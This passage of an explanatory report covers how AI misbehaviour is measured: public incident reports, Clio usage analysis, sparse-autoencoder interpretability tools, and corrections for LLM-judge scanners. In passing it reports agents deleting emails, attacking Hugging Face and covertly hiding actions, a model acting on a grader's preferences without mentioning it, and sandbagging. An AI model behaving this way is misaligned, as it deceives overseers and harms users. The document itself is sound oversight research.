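The researchers dealt best with the growth in posting. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, but incidents grew much faster than either. The growth in incidents remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the daily volume of both kinds of post. Their estimates imply growth of about 47% a month without the adjustment and roughly 27% with it.

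Neither comparison accounts for how much people used agents. An agent with access to someone's email can delete it, which a chatbot that only answers questions can't do. If people ran five times as many agent sessions in March as in October, incidents could have risen fivefold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that several new agent products came out during those months.

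One of them was OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025, which was behind both the deleted emails and the blog post about the maintainer. The search terms included its current and earlier names. Since OpenClaw didn't exist in the first month, incidents involving it could only add to the later counts. A recount without OpenClaw would show how much of the rise came from this one product.

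Growing attention could also explain part of the rise. Merging 112 posts into one incident stops a viral story from directly inflating the count, but people who read the story may watch their own agents more closely and screenshot similar incidents. The share of screened posts that scored at least 5 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, which may mean that users had more serious incidents to report or that they learned to provide better evidence.

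Reports about a single model that its developer left unchanged would help separate these explanations. If those reports rose faster than use of the model, and people were still giving it similar tasks, greater alertness or more posting would be a likely cause. If screenshots of agents' ordinary mistakes had also risen fivefold, greater use or more reporting would probably account for much of the increase. On the present evidence, more incidents reached the public, and general growth in posting doesn't fully explain why. It is still unclear whether the models' behaviour became worse.

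### What companies can see and outsiders can verify

An incident reaches X only if a user notices it, recognises that it is unusual, is free to share it and wants to post it. Employees often can't publish transcripts from work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count.

Reporting bias is a particular problem for studying covert behaviour, because users can report only the concealment they discover. As with METR's cheating rates, reports could fall just because models had become better at hiding what they did. A company's classifiers may also miss successful concealment, but the company can at least search conversations in which the user noticed nothing wrong.

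A company also knows how many conversations it searched, so Anthropic could report a rate of 0.076%. The 698 incidents on X come from an unknown number of sessions, so there is no rate for them. The two approaches also cover different kinds of use. Clio's published results exclude business customers and developers who connect to Claude through its API. The search of X covered models from several companies, and many of the incidents involved coding agents, which a study of consumer chats would largely miss.

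Outsiders can check different parts of the two studies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published its search terms, its scoring prompt and links to many of the posts, so readers can check a score against the post itself, though they may not have the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's researchers published their classification prompts and the list of values with their frequencies. Outsiders cannot apply those prompts to the same conversations, because releasing the conversations would violate users' privacy.

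Public collections of conversations offer a partial substitute. Clio's developers also ran it on WildChat, a set of a million conversations that people shared in return for free access to chatbots. Anyone can repeat that analysis, but the users of a free research service differ from ordinary customers. For example, WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for an image generator.

In August 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which outside researchers run studies on Claude's usage data through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Annamalai and colleagues report that an outside privacy audit for the pilot failed to identify any users, but they object that it did not cover attackers among the researchers or their acquaintances, who would know what a study was designed to find. Wider access lets more people test a company's claims, but it also means more people could misuse the system.

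Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend comparing public reports with developers' internal monitoring data. A developer could apply the researchers' scoring rubric to a random sample of its own agent sessions each month and publish the rate of misbehaviour. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's sampling, but they could see whether that rate had risen along with the number of public reports.

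## Gemma Scope 2 and the analysis of stored activations

Searching millions of users' conversations shows a company only what its model wrote. Written reasoning can leave out what shaped an answer, as when o3 checkpoints acted on a grader's presumed preferences without mentioning the grader. Activations may hold some of the missing information, because the network computes them before it produces each token. But they are lists of several thousand numbers that people can't interpret directly, so researchers need a way to translate them into concepts people can name.

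Google DeepMind has published two large collections of tools for analysing a model's activations, Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Both consist mainly of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained on those activations. Google DeepMind says the newer collection is, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

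### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A single number in an activation rarely stands for a single concept. Many researchers think a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mix of all the numbers, and uses only a few directions for any one token. This would let a network represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to recover these directions, and they call the directions it learns features.

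The calculation for an activation x has three steps, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the technical paper on the release:

- Encoder: z = Ex + b
- Threshold: fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is greater than θᵢ, and otherwise fᵢ = 0
- Decoder: x̂ = Df + c

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E and adds constants b, which gives every feature a score. Each feature has its own threshold θ, and a score that doesn't exceed it becomes zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of the matrix D, then adds up the results and another set of constants c. The sum x̂ should be close to the original activation.

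Training adjusts the matrices, constants and thresholds to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, too many for anyone to interpret.

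A small example uses an activation of two numbers, x = (3.4, 3.7), and a dictionary of three features. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the constants are zero and every threshold is 4.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.4 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3.7 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5 | 5 |

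Only feature 3 is active, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The errors are 0.4 and −0.3, and their squares add up to 0.25. If λ is 1, the loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Lower thresholds for features 1 and 2 and a higher one for feature 3 would reproduce the activation exactly, but the two active features would make the loss 2, so training would favour the single feature.

If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.35 with the single feature and 0.2 with the pair, so training would favour the pair. The same activation then appears to contain two concepts instead of one. The features an autoencoder finds in a network therefore depend partly on the value of λ the researchers chose.

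Real dictionaries are much larger. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, the first Gemma Scope has dictionaries of between 16,384 and about a million features. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalised the difference between the number of active features and a target of 10 to 150 per token. They also penalised features that were active too often, and found they could eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. For most purposes, Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 features, with 30 to 60 active at a time.

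### From raw text to labelled features

To train the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 models on billions of tokens of text similar to that used to train Gemma. In each layer, they recorded the output of the attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. They also recorded the residual stream, a running total that each part of the network reads from and adds to.

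Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so their activations are similar. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, so a training batch of 4,096 could mix many documents. They suspect that a perfect shuffle would not have improved the results much, but they did not check this systematically. They trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens, using the most tokens for the widest dictionaries.

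A trained autoencoder provides unlabelled directions, called features. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. The first Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. A person spending one minute on each would need 250 working years to label them, so a language model does this reading too.

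A model read passages in which a feature was active and others in which it was not, and wrote an explanation to label the feature. To test the label, McDougall and colleagues gave a model the explanation and a random mix of passages, and asked the model to pick out those that had activated the feature. Rarer features tended to have better explanations. One of Google DeepMind's example features seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

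Researchers who already know what property they are looking for can start with it and search for related features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which introduces a similar collection for the Qwen family of open models, describes a contrastive method for doing this. Researchers gather one set of texts with the property and one without it, then find the features whose average activation differs most between the two sets.

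A good label still doesn't establish that the model uses the feature. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and got a reply entirely in English. In Google DeepMind's demonstration, activating a set of pirate features in Gemma 3 produces a reply that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure. Both are selected examples, and they don't show how often steering works or what else it changes.

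### Why moving the data becomes the bottleneck

An autoencoder is much smaller than the model it analyses, so it can process a batch of activations very quickly. In an example from Lieberum and colleagues, eight of Google's TPU chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch for an autoencoder with 131,000 features. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each, a batch of 4,096 activations is about 59 megabytes. The disks therefore have to supply about 1.3 gigabytes per second to keep the chips busy.

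Researchers also train several autoencoders on the same activations, for example to compare different values of λ. Lieberum and colleagues set up servers that read the data once and kept recent batches in memory for all the training jobs. If each job had read the data from disk separately, ten jobs would have needed ten times the read speed. Several servers shared the reading for each point in the network. When a job crashed or fell behind, the servers could reread the data to supply the batches it had missed.

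The project could instead have recomputed activations during training and discarded them after use. This would have saved most of its 20 pebibytes of storage, but required running the full model again for each new round of training.

By a rough estimate, recomputing activations from Gemma 2 9B instead of reading them from storage would quadruple the computation needed to train a single autoencoder with 131,000 features on the model's last layer. Running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. Gemma 2 9B therefore needs about 18 billion operations per token to reach its last layer. The autoencoder has about 940 million parameters, so training it takes about 5.6 billion operations per token.

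If one run of the model supplies activations to 20 autoencoders at once, the extra computation falls to less than a billion operations per token for each autoencoder. But the researchers have to choose all 20 designs before they start. Lieberum and colleagues also recommend recomputing activations for teams that can't read them from disk fast enough.

### The scale of the two releases

The main release of the first Gemma Scope contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 if versions with different numbers of active features count separately. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B but only three layers of the 27B model. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

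Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total across many separate tools.

The newer release also covers the chat versions of the models much more fully. McDougall and colleagues took prompts from two public collections of conversations and had the Gemma models write replies. They continued training the existing autoencoders on activations from this text, which was faster and more stable than training new ones from scratch. Jailbreaks and refusals occur in chat, so tools trained only on web pages and books might represent them badly.

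### Transcoders and connections between layers

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder describes what one part of the network does. The transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again as a sum of a few features. It is trained to make ‖y − ŷ‖² small, where y is the true output and ŷ is the prediction.

Researchers can use transcoders to follow a computation from one layer to another. Suppose a transcoder feature has a strength of 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), so it adds (3, 4) to the residual stream. If a feature in a later layer reads along the direction (1, 0), the earlier feature directly contributes 3 to its score. These direct contributions add up when the attention patterns and scaling are held fixed, so researchers can list the earlier features that activated a later one and how much each contributed.

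MLPs also perform some computation that is close to a fixed linear transformation, such as rotating information already present. A skip transcoder models this part with a separate matrix S, so its prediction is Df + c + Sx, and the features only have to describe the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding S reduced the error for the same number of active features.

A single concept may be spread over several layers, so tools trained on one layer at a time can give an incomplete picture. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes crosscoders, which learn shared features for four layers of a model, and cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct the MLP outputs of all layers together. A cross-layer transcoder's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team trained them only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

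In one test, the researchers gave the 1-billion-parameter model the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" and traced the features that influenced its next token. The cross-layer transcoder used fewer features than the single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence, which makes the explanation shorter. The test involved a simple abbreviation, so it doesn't show that researchers can trace the reasons for a complicated decision in the same way.

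### Refusals, jailbreaks and unfaithful reasoning

Google DeepMind says researchers can use the chat tools to study refusals, jailbreaks and whether a chain of thought is faithful, but it did not report findings on these topics. McDougall and colleagues likewise list jailbreaks and unfaithful chains of thought among the problems Gemma Scope 2 may help with. They say earlier work at Anthropic on cross-layer transcoders opened up new ways to study both.

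The first Gemma Scope is better evidence that outsiders find such tools useful. According to Google DeepMind, it supported research on hallucinations, identifying secret knowledge in models, and training safer models. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* has a demonstration where anyone can explore safety-related features of the 27B chat model.

To study jailbreaks, a researcher could apply the contrastive method to two sets of harmful requests, one that the model refuses and one that a jailbreak gets it to answer. If a feature is much weaker in the second set, the researcher could strengthen it and check whether the model refuses again. This check is needed because the feature might just reflect the odd wording of the jailbreak.

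Unfaithful reasoning is harder to study because the researcher must first know what influenced the answer. OpenAI's intervention evaluations help because the researchers add a hint to the prompt themselves. If a feature for the hint is active while the model writes an explanation that never mentions it, the model has probably represented the hint without reporting it. But the feature could be active merely because the hint is in the prompt, so the researcher would also have to suppress the feature and see whether the answer changes.

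### Random networks can get similar scores

Both kinds of study depend on correct labels, but a high score for a label may mean less than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They used open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of similar size, and in another they used the models as they were before training.

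For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a language model write an explanation of each one. The model then read passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 means the explanation is no better than guessing.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Measures of reconstruction error were also often similar. The scores separated the two better in small models, which fits an earlier finding that they worked for a single-layer network. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input for each token with new random numbers every time it appeared. The scores fell close to 0.5, which shows that the test can detect when there is nothing to explain.

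A likely reason is that text already has a simple structure. A random network gives a word the same starting numbers each time it appears, and some of that regularity survives through its layers. A feature that responds to one word is easy to explain and scores well, even though the network did not have to learn anything to produce it. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may be describing such a network correctly, but a high score is not evidence of learned reasoning.

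Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of the trained models were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. For a feature labelled "online scams", a useful check would be whether it responds to a scam that contains none of the usual words.

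### What the reconstruction leaves out

In the example above, feature 3 reconstructed all but about 1% of the activation's squared length. A researcher who reads only the list of active features would not know that the remaining 1% exists. If it contained the sign of deception they were looking for, the search would miss it.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of an activation that autoencoders fail to reconstruct, using Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the activation could typically predict about half of this error, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders, so the error was not just noise. The size of the error was even more predictable. Larger autoencoders made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

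The predictable part of the error probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. The unpredictable part is more worrying, because in the middle layers it stayed about the same as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part had a higher error and produced features that were harder to interpret. Leaving out either part made the model's predictions worse in proportion to the size of that part.

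These results suggest that larger dictionaries alone won't remove the error, but they don't rule out other methods. Engels and colleagues reduced the unpredictable part of the error slightly with a slower search for the best combination of features, and more by using features from earlier layers. For now, a feature list is poor evidence that something is absent, as were the classifier sweeps in the Hugging Face investigation.

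### How very large activations distort the results

Researchers usually report how much of the variation in the activations an autoencoder explains. For certain tokens, often the first in a text, some networks produce enormous values in a few entries of the activations. These values help direct the network's attention and may have little to do with what the text means. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these large values distort both the training of autoencoders and this measure of how well they perform.

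In the middle layers of the ten language models tested, 70% to 99.9% of all variation in the activations lay along a single direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well can therefore explain nearly all the variation while missing much of what lies outside it. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the main direction unexplained.

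The effect on training is less obvious. An autoencoder can represent the value (10, 0) with one feature in the direction (1, 0) at strength 10. It can also use two features in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 6.25, because their second numbers cancel out. Many autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and their training favours neither solution. The outcome then depends on the random numbers used at the start of training.

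Removing one of the two features leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), which is far from the original value, so a test that deletes features one at a time will rate both as very important. When Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder with a different random start, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in five of the models, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Researchers often study the most important features, and in these models they would have picked the least reliable ones.

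Delisle and Tan subtract the main direction before training and add it back to the result afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved reconstruction outside the main direction. People with an existing autoencoder can get much of the benefit without retraining by leaving out of the ranking any features that partly follow the main direction. This removes less than 4% of the features.

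The problem affects published collections to different degrees. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the main direction was typically about 2.1 times the overall figure. In the first Gemma Scope, the two were almost equal. For *Qwen-Scope*, the ratio was 98.8 when Delisle and Tan included every activation, but about 1.03 when they removed the extreme ones. The Qwen researchers had also removed extreme activations during training. They did not publish their cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried three, and each removed about 0.8% of activations in the layers they tested.

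With or without the correction, only 44% to 68% of all features in the dictionary recurred in a second training run. A single feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has one matching concept. Delisle and Tan cite other research suggesting that groups of features are more stable, because together they cover much the same directions each time. A finding is more convincing if it also appears with an autoencoder trained from a different random start.

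Better rankings also gave only modest control over behaviour. In a grammar test, the researchers adjusted five highly ranked features to make a model switch between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they left out the unreliable features, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively.

### How far the method reaches

Most published autoencoders are for models far smaller than the leading systems. The largest open models in the collections discussed here are:

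| Model | Parameters | Layers with autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 3 of 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | All |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | All 64 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | All 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Layer 37 |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models, of which only Qwen3.5-27B is a version trained to follow instructions. The other six are base versions, so they are less suitable for studying how an assistant refuses or deceives.

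DeepSeek R1 is about 19 times the size of the largest Qwen model in the table. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced the first public autoencoders for a model that large, and for any true reasoning model. Goodfire found that R1 differed qualitatively from other language models and needed new steering methods, so results from small models that don't reason at length may not carry over to models like R1.

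R1 is also too large for most independent researchers to run. Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* therefore supplies databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature in its two autoencoders, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Outsiders can see which texts activated a feature without running the model, but they can't steer the model or try new prompts.

Long agent runs make storage difficult again. Schoen estimated 100 million tokens for one attempt at a UK AISI test. If a model with the dimensions of Qwen3.5-27B wrote that many, its activations would take up about a terabyte per layer at 2 bytes per number, or 66 terabytes for all 64 layers.

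Keeping only the active features would take much less space, about 2 terabytes if each token has 50 features and each feature's index and strength take 6 bytes. But the feature list omits whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Investigators who expect to need better tools later should also keep the text and a copy of the network so they can recompute the activations.

Features can also help researchers sort data without reading it. *Qwen-Scope* treats the features active at the end of a test question as a fingerprint of the abilities the question requires. For instance, one mathematics benchmark includes a question about the percentage of spools of thread that are blue, and another includes one about the percentage of socks that are red. Both require the same calculation. If many questions activate the same features, the benchmark may contain more questions than it needs. However,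 the fingerprint comes from a single token, so it can't capture abilities that a model uses only later, while working out the answer.

For closed models, this kind of analysis is largely limited to the developers. Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but Lieberum and colleagues point out that outside researchers can't easily build on autoencoders for proprietary models.

Activation monitors, which OpenAI is considering for GPT-6 Astra, can work without a full dictionary of features. A developer who wants to detect one thing, such as awareness of being tested, can train a simple classifier on labelled activations and keep only its score for each token. This takes far fewer resources than an autoencoder, but the classifier can find only what the developer thought to label. Autoencoders may reveal concepts that nobody was looking for, but they produce millions of features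 that another model has to label.

If Goodfire's assessment agreement with OpenAI includes access to activations, an outside group could check what a leading closed model represents internally without relying on the developer's account.

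## Estimating how common a behaviour is when a model does the reading

Anthropic's 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion and the counts of 698 incidents on X and roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face all depend on which records a language model flagged. Such a model misses some real cases and flags some records that don't qualify. Researchers who know both error rates can estimate the number of real cases from the number of flags. For rare behaviours, they need more precise error rates than a small labelled set can provide.

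### What a scanner's flags mean

Prevalence is the share of transcripts that really show the behaviour. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of those transcripts that the scanner flags. Specificity is the share of the other transcripts that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and in 100 of them an agent deletes its own logs. The company's scanner catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (a specificity of 99%). It therefore flags 90 real cases and 9,999 of the other 999,900 transcripts, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags are correct. Anyone who treated the flagged share as the prevalence would report 1.01%, about a hundred times the true figure of 0.01%.

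If 100,000 of the million transcripts showed the behaviour, 91% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. Precision measured on a test set with many real cases is therefore a poor estimate of precision in ordinary traffic.

### Correcting the flagged share

Flags come from real cases the scanner caught and innocent transcripts it got wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

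*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) collects the terms that contain the prevalence:

flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the million transcripts, this is (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000089 / 0.89 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. But the top line is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in the specificity ruins the result:

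| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated cases per million |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −1,025 |
| 99.0% (correct) | 100 |
| 99.1% | 1,222 |

An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Using 80% instead of 90% gives an estimate of 113 cases. People would have to label about 38,000 transcripts that don't contain the behaviour to measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point at 95% confidence, and the table shows that even that precision would not be enough.

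Real labelled sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether the items in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from different reviewers of scientific papers, were similar, and then applied the correction. In the labelled set, the classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Whenever it flagged less than 3.2% of a group as similar, the formula gave a negative number, and the researchers reported zero. That threshold is the false-alarm rate measured on the labelled set, three mistakes in 94 pairs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals.

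The correction works better for common outcomes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones. Intervals around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

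They also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they used a tenth of the users' votes as the labelled set. The correction reduced the average error for all six models tested, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

A team could instead ignore the judge and calculate the rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on this method, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Their condition for improving on it implies that, for a rare behaviour, the judge's false-alarm rate has to be below roughly the prevalence, whereas in the example the false-alarm rate is a hundred times higher than the prevalence.

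### When the error rates change

The correction also assumes that the scanner makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled transcripts as on the rest. It does not require the two sets to contain the same share of real cases, as Lee and colleagues show.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges marked answers from two models as correct or incorrect. The table gives sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the answer.

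| Subject | Judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

The formula divides by this number, so a value of 0.094 multiplies any error in the numerator by more than ten. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one comparison ranked the less accurate model as the more accurate with high confidence. A developer runs the same risk if it measures its scanner's error rates on an old model's transcripts and then uses them to correct the results for a new model.

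*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner for inconsistent reasoning that uses the same model to scan every system under study, to put all the measurements on the same scale. Fiedler's figures show that using one model doesn't guarantee this, because its accuracy can depend on which system's answers it reads.

A more robust method starts from a human-labelled random sample of the transcripts in question and adjusts it:

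prevalence = share found by people in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose people find the behaviour in 10% of the sample, and the scanner flags 14% of the sample but 12% of the full set. The sample probably contained slightly too many cases, so the method subtracts the two-point difference multiplied by λ, a weight that researchers choose to reduce random error. If λ is 0.5, the estimate becomes 9%. In Fiedler's simulations this method stayed reliable as the judge got worse, but it needs new labels for every model. The labelled transcripts must also be a fair sample, because having too many real cases would bias the result.

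### What a sample can rule out

If a share p of all transcripts shows a behaviour, the chance of finding none in n random transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. Someone who reads 300 random transcripts and finds no case can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of all transcripts show the behaviour.

Ruling out a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 transcripts without a case. A person would need 75 working years to read them, at five hours for each transcript of 100,000 tokens. If a scanner reads them instead and people judge all its flags to be false alarms, the upper bound on prevalence becomes 3 / (n × sensitivity), where n is the number of transcripts. With a sensitivity of 90%, the bound for the same 30,000 transcripts rises to 1 in 9,000.

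An exact interval is more useful when a sample does contain cases, or when nearly every item passes. In the Hugging Face investigation, an analysis agent found a definite or probable author for 99 of 100 sampled messages. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. If the true share were at the lower end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of 99 or more successes. The investigators' estimate of "well over 95%" fits the most likely value, but the sample doesn't quite exclude 95%. For the 93 messages traced to an exact tool call, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%. Neither interval accounts for wrong matches.

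### Reading both flagged and unflagged transcripts

People can avoid the specificity problem by checking a random sample of the flagged transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing unflagged transcripts too, since anything the scanner missed will be among them.

In the million-transcript example, suppose people read 1,000 of the 10,089 flagged transcripts and 1,000 of the 989,911 unflagged ones. They would confirm about nine of the flags, which scales up to 91 real cases among all the flagged transcripts, with an exact interval of roughly 42 to 172. They would almost certainly find no cases in the unflagged sample, but that result would still be consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed cases. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the unflagged transcripts, so reading more flagged ones would hardly help.

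The reviewers also have to weight the two groups by their real sizes. Otherwise, if they found nine cases among 2,000 transcripts, they would estimate a prevalence of 0.45%, which is 45 times too high.

Estimating how many cases a scanner misses takes less work with planted cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic transcripts when natural examples of a category are too rare, but synthetic ones may be easier to recognise than real ones. METR gave the same warning about the prompted sandbagging in MALT.

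### A cheap scanner followed by a costly one

A team can also run a cheap model as a broad scanner over every transcript and pass only the ones it flags to a better, more costly model. The following calculation assumes that each transcript is 100,000 tokens long, that the cheap model costs $0.10 per million tokens and the costly one $5, and that checking a flag takes $15 of a person's time. It ignores the cost of the models' output. The cheap model catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The costly model has the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity as before, and the two models' errors are independent.

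| | Costly model reads everything | Cheap model reads first |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | – | $10,000 |
| Transcripts for the costly model | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |
| Costly model | $500,000 | $25,045 |
| Flags for people to check | 10,089 | about 585 |
| Human review | $151,335 | about $8,800 |
| Total | about $651,000 | about $44,000 |
| Real cases found | 90 | 85 or 86 |

The two-stage design costs about a fifteenth as much and loses four or five real cases. These estimates assume that the two models make errors independently, which is doubtful. If both wrongly flag the same harmless transcripts, people will have many more than 585 flags to check, but if both miss the same real cases, adding the first stage loses fewer than the table's estimate. Running the costly model on 3,000 random transcripts that the cheap model did not flag would cost another $1,500. This might reveal a serious fault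 in the first stage, but it would be unlikely to catch any of the five cases that stage is expected to miss.

### How language-model judges err

Error rates measured on short transcripts may not hold for long ones. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that leading models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. If a scanner misses 5% of cases in short transcripts and ten times that share in long ones, its sensitivity falls from 95% to 50%. Correcting the scanner's count with the old 95% figure would then give only about half the true number of cases in long transcripts.

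Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used transcripts with known labels to study the effect of a judge's instructions. A scripted customer-service agent handled refunds correctly, and software then inserted a single fault into some of its runs. This produced 100 clean transcripts and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four kinds, such as refunding the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

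The main judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, flagged all 200 faults of those four kinds and none of the 100 clean runs when told to check each step. When given the same steps but told to judge only the final reply, it flagged 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

In another version, the judge read only the customer's request and the final reply, so it could not detect these faults. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind, but it flagged the identical replies in clean runs just as often. Sensitivity alone would have made it look moderately good. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a sensitivity of 99% because it flagged 397 of the 400 transcripts.

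The judge's error rates also changed after an update to the software that ran the model, even though the input stayed the same. The reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs before the update and 23 after it. A team that corrects for its judge's errors therefore has to measure them again after such an update.

The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real traffic were faulty, the judge's precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. The experiment used small models and one artificial setting, so its exact rates won't apply to the models that large developers use as scanners.

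### Leniency and disagreement with people

Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models, by an amount that varies between datasets. Two of the experiments are relevant to this, but neither is conclusive. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from the older Gemma 3 than when they came from Qwen. Mistral Large, which is from a different company, showed nearly the same gap, so the relationship between the two Gemma models is probably not the main cause.

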